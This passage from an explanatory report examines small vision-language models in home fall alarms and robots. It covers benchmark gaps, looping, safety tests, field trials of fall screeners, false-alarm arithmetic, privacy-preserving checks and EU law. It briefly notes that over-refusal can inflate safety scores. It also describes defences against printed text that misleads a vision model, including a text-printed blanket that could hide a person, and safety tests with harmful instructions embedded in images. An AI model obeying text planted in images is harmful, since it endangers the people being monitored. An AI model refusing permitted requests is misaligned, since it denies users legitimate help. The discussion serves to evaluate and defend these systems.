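None of these image filters removes a large, readable sign. Heavy blur reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's compliance from 43 to 25 percent, but it could also erase the hand behind the sofa. A fall alarm doesn't need to read, so a small text detector could cover any words before the VLM processes the frame. This requires another network, and an attacker could exploit it to hide a person from the VLM with a blanket printed with text. A document app can't use this defence because it has to read the text.

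NVIDIA recommends safety controls outside the model, which give the best protection when a robot can hurt someone. Text on a sign and noise in a camera image don't affect a bumper or distance sensor connected directly to the brakes. Such a sensor adds some hardware but uses none of the VLM's computing time. The robot should stop when the sensor detects an obstacle, even if the model's answer is "go".

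## What tests and field trials show about a deployed system

Benchmarks consist mostly of short questions about harmless pictures. A model that does well on them may still repeat itself endlessly in a long description, reveal someone's personal details in response to hostile questions, or raise false alarms all day in an ordinary bedroom. Testers need long answers to find the repetition, hostile questions to find the leaks, and weeks of recording to find the false alarms.

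### Repetition and refusals in VisionPsy-Nano

Hashmi and colleagues tested VisionPsy-Nano for endless repetition with 395 prompts that call for long answers, such as explaining a chart step by step or listing everything in a picture. A program counted replies as loops if they kept repeating phrases, sentences or lines without recovering.

| Stage of training | Benchmark average, full version | Loops in 395, full version | Loops in 395, Flash |
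|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.9 | 4 (1.01%) | 4 (1.01%) |
| Before the last stage | 62.3 | 17 (4.30%) | 6 (1.52%) |
| After the last stage | 62.3 | 1 (0.25%) | 2 (0.51%) |

The full version looped about four times as often after most of its training, while its benchmark average rose by more than 7 points. The benchmarks couldn't detect the increase in looping because their answers end after a few tokens, before a loop can develop.

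Hashmi and colleagues conclude that training made looping worse in both versions and that the last stage fixed it. The counts support this for the full version, but Flash's change from 4 to 6 to 2 could easily be chance. The finished model looped only once, but that is not enough to show that it is better than the base model, and its true rate on prompts like these could be as high as about 1.4 percent.

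The last stage of training used the same detection rules as the test to pick examples of looping for the model to avoid. The model may therefore have learned to avoid only the loops that those rules detect, and a reply that repeatedly said the same thing in new words might still pass.

Loops are dangerous mainly if the alarm program doesn't cut off long replies. Flash produces about 28 tokens a second on a Pixel 9, so a loop that ran to a limit of 4,096 tokens would occupy the phone for almost two and a half minutes. The living-room camera would miss its next two checks during that time.

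Hashmi and colleagues tested safety with 288 hostile cases covering eight kinds of harm, some with harmful instructions written inside the image. A reply passed if the model refused or safely redirected the request. The full version passed more often than the base model on seven of the eight kinds of harm. The pass rate rose from 67 to 81 percent for personal data leaks, from 44 to 67 percent for illegal activity and from 64 to 81 percent for misinformation.

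These percentages rest on few cases. Hashmi and colleagues don't give the number in each category, but the figures fit an even split with 36 cases in each. In that case, passes on personal data would have risen from 24 to 29. That gain is encouraging but could be partly luck, and about seven of the 36 attempts would still have succeeded.

The judge was again Qwen3.6-27B, the model's teacher. If Qwen fails to recognise some way of leaking personal data, the student could have kept that fault through training and still passed the test. Hashmi and colleagues report no check of the safety grades with other judges. A model that refused every request would also get full marks. The researchers used harmless requests in training to limit needless refusals, but do not report how many remain.

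The same teacher also searched for weaknesses people hadn't thought of. Over 300 rounds, it wrote 18,148 questions about pictures, graded the student's answers and updated a list of faults. The list began with 13 suspected faults, and the teacher added 24 more, including invented objects, counting errors in cluttered scenes and nonsense in simple arithmetic. The student got 78 percent of the graded questions wholly or partly wrong, but this isn't an ordinary error rate, because the teacher kept returning to the kinds of pictures the student failed on.

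The teacher had found all 24 new faults by round 51, and another 10,872 graded questions revealed no more. This is good evidence that the search had found all it could, but weaker evidence that no other faults exist. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't find mistakes the teacher doesn't recognise. The pictures also came from public collections, which may include few images of elderly women lying partly hidden behind a sofa. The maker of a fall alarm could run the same kind of search on the compressed model it intends to ship, using pictures from real homes.

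### A fall screener in a laboratory and a bedroom

Junca and Junca tested the same fall screener on laboratory recordings and in an occupied room, which makes their study unusually useful. Every clip went to Gemini 3.8 Flash on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, so the study didn't test local processing, but many of the problems they met would affect any fall alarm.

The laboratory recordings come from a public collection in which six adults aged 27 to 37 staged falls in front of a thermal sensor. From these, Junca and Junca cut 438 clips of falls, each up to nine seconds long, and 563 clips in which nobody fell. For the home test, they used their own prototype to record a bedroom with a desk for eight days in September 2026. Members of their team also staged falls there.

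| | Laboratory | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal image, pixels | 32 × 24 | 160 × 120 |
| Sound | no | yes |
| Visible falls detected | 279 of 414 | 4 of 9 |
| Falls from bed detected | 0 of 24 | not tested |
| Falls hidden from the camera detected | not tested | 0 of 15 |
| False alarms | 0 of 499 clips | 0 of 395 clips |
| False alarms in the recordings of bed falls | 12 of 64 clips | not tested |

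The main laboratory results, 67 percent of falls detected with no false alarms, exclude the recordings of falls from bed. In those recordings, the model missed every fall and mistook 12 scenes of someone lying down on the bed for falls. Junca and Junca report these errors and explain that at such low resolution, a person on the bed looks almost the same as one on the floor beside it. The omission matters because old people do fall out of bed, and an alarm has to handle those falls.

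The model's written reasons explain most of the 135 other misses. In 87 cases, the model described the movement as deliberate, such as crouching or sitting down, probably because the performers got up within seconds. In another 34, it replied that the person had gone out of view, which the prompt defined as not a fall, even though 28 of those replies described someone collapsing or dropping quickly.

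In the bedroom, the model detected 4 of 9 visible falls (44 percent), compared with 67 percent in the other setting. Nine falls are too few to show that the model did worse there, since the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. The bedroom also had a sharper camera, sound and a different view, which makes the two settings hard to compare. Four of the five missed falls ended at the edge of the picture, where the model again applied the rule about going out of view.

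A more serious gap is that the model missed all 22 clips that began with a person already on the floor, including some from a simulated wait of about 20 minutes. Its prompt was about a collapse, which those clips didn't show. Junca and Junca therefore recommend adding a second question about whether someone is on the floor now, and for how long. The living-room camera's prompt already includes the first part of that question, so the camera could detect a person whose fall it missed, but it would also raise more false alarms about people lying on yoga mats.

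The study's most encouraging result is that the system raised no false alarms in 76 hours of ordinary life, but that result is compatible with up to 1.2 false alarms a day, or 438 a year. A warm body was also in view in only 10 percent of frames over the eight days. If the same share applies to those 76 hours, somebody was in view for only about eight of them. An 84-year-old who rarely leaves home would be in view much more often, giving the model many more chances to raise a false alarm.

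The third reason is that Junca and Junca left out one afternoon. They had been testing the system's spoken response, but the loudspeaker wasn't ready, so no record marked the session as a test. They relied on memory to identify it as one, and excluded it after learning that the model had reported a fall during it. The person had dropped behind the bed and come back on all fours, so the report may have been right. Counting that afternoon as ordinary life would give one false alarm in 80 hours.

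The two conventional detectors wrongly reported a fall in only 1.1 percent of the laboratory clips without one, but in 11 and 19 percent of ordinary clips in the bedroom. They still detected 6 and 7 of the 9 visible falls, more than the VLM did with its original prompt.

Some of the problems came from using a hosted model. Three successive versions of Gemini Flash detected 86, 80 and then 69 percent of the same laboratory falls, so a provider's update could make an alarm less sensitive without the daughter knowing. Identical requests got different verdicts on 41 of 1,001 clips. During the study, the time per request rose from about 9 seconds to between 50 and 170 seconds, and requests often got no answer.

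A local model has an advantage here because its weights stay the same until somebody installs an update, and it doesn't depend on a distant server that can become overloaded. Junca and Junca cite work that traces changes in a model's answers to the way servers group requests, which shouldn't affect a device that handles one picture at a time.

The study also measured how detection declines at lower resolutions, which are more private. When Junca and Junca averaged the laboratory images down to 16 × 12 pixels, detection fell from 69 to 48 percent, and at 8 × 6 pixels it fell to 34 percent. Real sensors of that size would probably do worse because they are noisier than an averaged picture. A designer who chooses a coarse sensor for data minimisation has to check that it still detects well enough for its purpose.

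Both researchers are founders of Senecta, which is developing the screener and paid for the work. They published the laboratory clips, prompts and answers, so others can check those results. They kept the home recordings private because the recordings contain people's conversations.

### Other trials are few

Researchers have published few field trials of small VLMs making decisions on the device. Most of the closest studies either didn't use a small VLM or didn't take place in an ordinary home.

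*A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) reports that a conventional detector recognised 116 of 117 falls in still images and raised no false alarms on 111 images without a fall. A second trial recorded 20 fall actions in an author's home, which is a more realistic setting than a laboratory. However, the false-alarm result is based on fewer images than the living-room camera takes in two hours.

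In *Toward Dignity-Aware AI*, Shao, Otani and colleagues (2025) ran a fall detector on an NVIDIA Jetson board, using recordings from body-worn motion sensors. They trained it by federated learning, in which each site trains its own copy and shares only the model's parameters. They simulated five sites by dividing up one data set. The false-positive rate was 3.1 percent when the sites had a similar mix of data and 7.5 percent when the mixes differed. Real homes differ much more than these simulated sites. They have built a test room with sensors but have not yet carried out their planned evaluation in care facilities.

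*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* describes a complete camera system that runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, inexpensive computer. The paper reports running times and sample alerts, which show that the system works and can write a sensible alert, but not how often its alerts are wrong.

Older trials with other sensors suggest that performance will drop outside the laboratory. Junca and Junca cite a test of thirteen published fall-detection methods for body-worn motion sensors on 29 real falls. The methods caught 57 percent of the falls on average and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms per day. In another study they cite, a camera method that had matched the best results on simulated falls did much worse on months of video from homes.

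There is also some evidence on how VLMs handle falls filmed in uncontrolled settings. Open models with 8 billion parameters detected a fair share of the falls, but they mostly described a fallen person as "lying". That answer would be marked wrong in a test of fall detection, yet it is the information the living-room camera is meant to provide, so a trial has to test the same task that the product will perform.

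The shortage of trials is understandable because falls are rare, many old people won't want a camera in the bedroom, and visitors have to agree too. But it leaves buyers with little more than benchmark scores and the manufacturer's claims to judge the system by.

### One real fall and 5,256 false alarms

Rare events make even a small error rate expensive. The rates in the following example are invented. Suppose the woman in the living room falls once a year and the camera's model wrongly answers yes in 1 percent of its checks. One check a minute makes 525,600 a year, so the model gives

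525,600 × 0.01 = 5,256

false alarms against one real fall. Even if the model never misses a fall, only one alarm in 5,257 is genuine. The daughter would probably switch off the camera within a week, so a model that is right 99 percent of the time would protect nobody.

A robot checks for unsafe actions much more often than a camera that runs once a minute. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs notice unsafe actions in household videos, gives the model a two-second stretch of video every 1.5 seconds. At 2,400 checks an hour, a robot that wrongly stopped on 1 percent of them would stop 24 times an hour. The best-performing models often warned too early, and larger models weren't always better.

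One remedy is to sound the alarm only after several yes answers in a row. If errors were independent, like rolls of a die, the probability of a false yes would fall from 0.01 for one answer to 0.01² = 0.0001 for two in a row and 0.000001 for three.

But successive frames aren't independent, because a coat on the floor or a reflection in the television can mislead the model for an hour. Let N be the number of checks in a year, f the share that are false alarms, and r the chance that one false yes is followed by another. The false answers then come in runs. Of the N × f false answers, a share 1 − r are the last in their run, so there are N × f × (1 − r) runs. A run reaches k frames with probability r^(k−1). If the program sends one alarm per run, the number of false alarms in a year is

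A = N × f × (1 − r) × r^(k−1).

| Yes answers required in a row | False alarms a year, independent frames (r = 0.01) | False alarms a year, similar frames (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,203 | 526 |
| 2 | 52 | 473 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 426 |
| 10 | practically none | 204 |

Errors cluster when frames are similar, so the daughter gets 526 alarms instead of thousands. Waiting for three yes answers removes only about a fifth of them, and she still gets more than one false alarm a day. A second check helps more if something has changed since the first, for example if the program uses a different sensor or asks the woman whether she is all right.

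Requiring three yes answers also delays the response to a real fall by at least two minutes. That matters little if the person would otherwise spend the night on the floor, but it is far too long for a robot about to hit someone. If the model recognises the fallen woman in 80 percent of frames and its errors are independent, it recognises her in all of the first three only 51 percent of the time (0.8³). It gets more chances while she stays there, but if she is half hidden behind the sofa, it may miss her in every frame for the same reason, in which case more frames won't help.

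These figures also determine how long a trial has to run. If the model checks once a minute and the daughter would tolerate one false alarm a month, it can be wrong in only one check out of 43,800. When a tester sees no errors in n independent checks, the true error rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the model meets the target would therefore take 131,400 checks without an error, or 91 days. Frames from one living room resemble one another, so 91 days there would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent checks. The maker would learn more from a week in each of thirteen homes.

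Measuring missed falls takes even longer. By the same rule, a tester would need about 30 falls with no misses to show that the model misses fewer than one in ten. At one fall per home each year, the tester would have to monitor 30 homes for a year and have an independent record of each fall.

### How to check a camera that keeps no pictures

A fall detector that discards every frame leaves no record of the falls it misses. A daughter who receives a false alarm finds out when she rings her mother, but if the device misses a fall, she gets no alert, just as when nothing has happened. Somebody may find her mother hours later, but without the frames nobody can tell whether the model failed, the lamp was off or the sofa blocked the camera's view. An owner may therefore think the device works well because nobody hears about its failures.

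In Junca and Junca's study, nobody had noted down a session with nine visible falls. They discovered it because the model had reported four of the falls, and they then looked through every clip from that day and found the five it had missed. If the prototype had deleted its recordings, they would not have found those five, and four correct alarms would have looked like a perfect result. Even with the recordings, if the model had missed all nine, they might never have looked, and the session would have counted as ordinary life.

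One recommendation is that a deployed system keep the clip, the request and the answer for every decision. These records would help find errors, but keeping them would remove much of the reason for local processing, because a year of bedroom pictures would be worth stealing even if they were stored only in the house.

A maker can instead ask some households for permission to keep a sample of frames. If it keeps only the frames that set off an alarm, it can count the false alarms but not the events the model missed. Keeping one frame in every thousand at random gives about 526 pictures a year, enough to learn what the model often gets wrong. But if the woman lies on the floor for half an hour, the sample has only a 3 percent chance of including any of the 30 frames from that time. The cleaner and the grandchildren also have to consent, and people who agree to this may live differently from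 those who refuse.

A short buffer would catch more misses with fewer pictures. The camera could keep the last twelve hours of frames in encrypted storage on the device, continuously overwriting the oldest. If the daughter arrives in the morning and finds her mother on the floor, she could press a button to save the night's frames for examination. Her mother should decide whether anybody may open them. This works only for misses that somebody discovers, and a thief who broke the encryption or a court that ordered the buffer's release could still get the frames.

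Staged events need no pictures of anyone's private life, and the tester knows the right answer in advance. The daughter could lie down on the rug once a month, in different places and at different times of day, and see whether her phone rings. Twelve successes in a year would be fairly good evidence, because a model that missed one such fall in five would have only a 7 percent chance of catching all twelve. Unlike a benchmark, the drill also tests the parser, the network and the phone. The drill's weakness is that a healthy woman of 55 lying down on purpose looks different from an 84-year-old who has slid off a chair in the dark.

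Logs without images can help explain a known failure. For each check, a device that detects falls could store the time, the answer, the probability of that answer, the brightness of the frame and the software version. If a user remembers falling at about two in the morning, the log can show whether the camera was running and whether the picture was too dark. It would also show a sudden change after a software update. But if the log contains only confident "no" answers, it can't show whether the floor was empty or the model was wrong. The log is private too, so the device should delete it after a few weeks.

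In a trial without action, the model runs and records its answers but doesn't alert anybody. This is a good way to count alarms before they annoy people. To identify false alarms and missed falls, the tester needs to compare the model's answers with another source, such as a nurse's rounds, a pressure mat or an alarm button the woman already wears. The trial also raises an ethical problem if the model correctly detects a fall and nobody is alerted, so somebody should receive the alarms during the trial, even if the family doesn't yet rely on them.

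None of these methods measures both kinds of error cheaply and privately. Before launch, a maker could get reasonable estimates by staging falls in several homes, then running the system for a few months with its alerts turned off in the homes of volunteers who allow some pictures. After that, most households could keep no images and rely on drills and short logs, which would limit the loss of privacy to a few people who have agreed to it. The maker could repeat the volunteer trial after each major update.

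### What European law requires

European product law will soon require some testing and monitoring, with duties that depend on what the device does. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital components, whether they process data locally or on the manufacturer's servers. According to its introduction, smart-home products with security functions, such as baby monitors and alarm systems, should be assessed more strictly before sale. Most of the rules apply from 11 December 2027 (*Article 71 Entry into force and application*).

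The duty to report security problems has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A flaw that attackers are using to get into the camera's software clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a printed sign that fools the model would. The Act concerns cybersecurity, so an alarm doesn't breach it merely by missing falls when no attacker is involved.

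The EU's AI Act deals more directly with wrong answers, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Those duties include managing risks, keeping logs, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which according to the National Law Review include employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

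An ordinary household fall alarm may belong to neither group. If its maker sells it as a medical device that needs outside approval, the duties would apply from August 2028. A camera that monitors employees could fall under the earlier date. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Makers of borderline products may therefore soon have a clearer answer.

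The amendment takes robots that count as machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. It requires the Commission to add equivalent duties, including logging, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, to the EU's machinery rules. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, those rules should apply by 2 August 2028.
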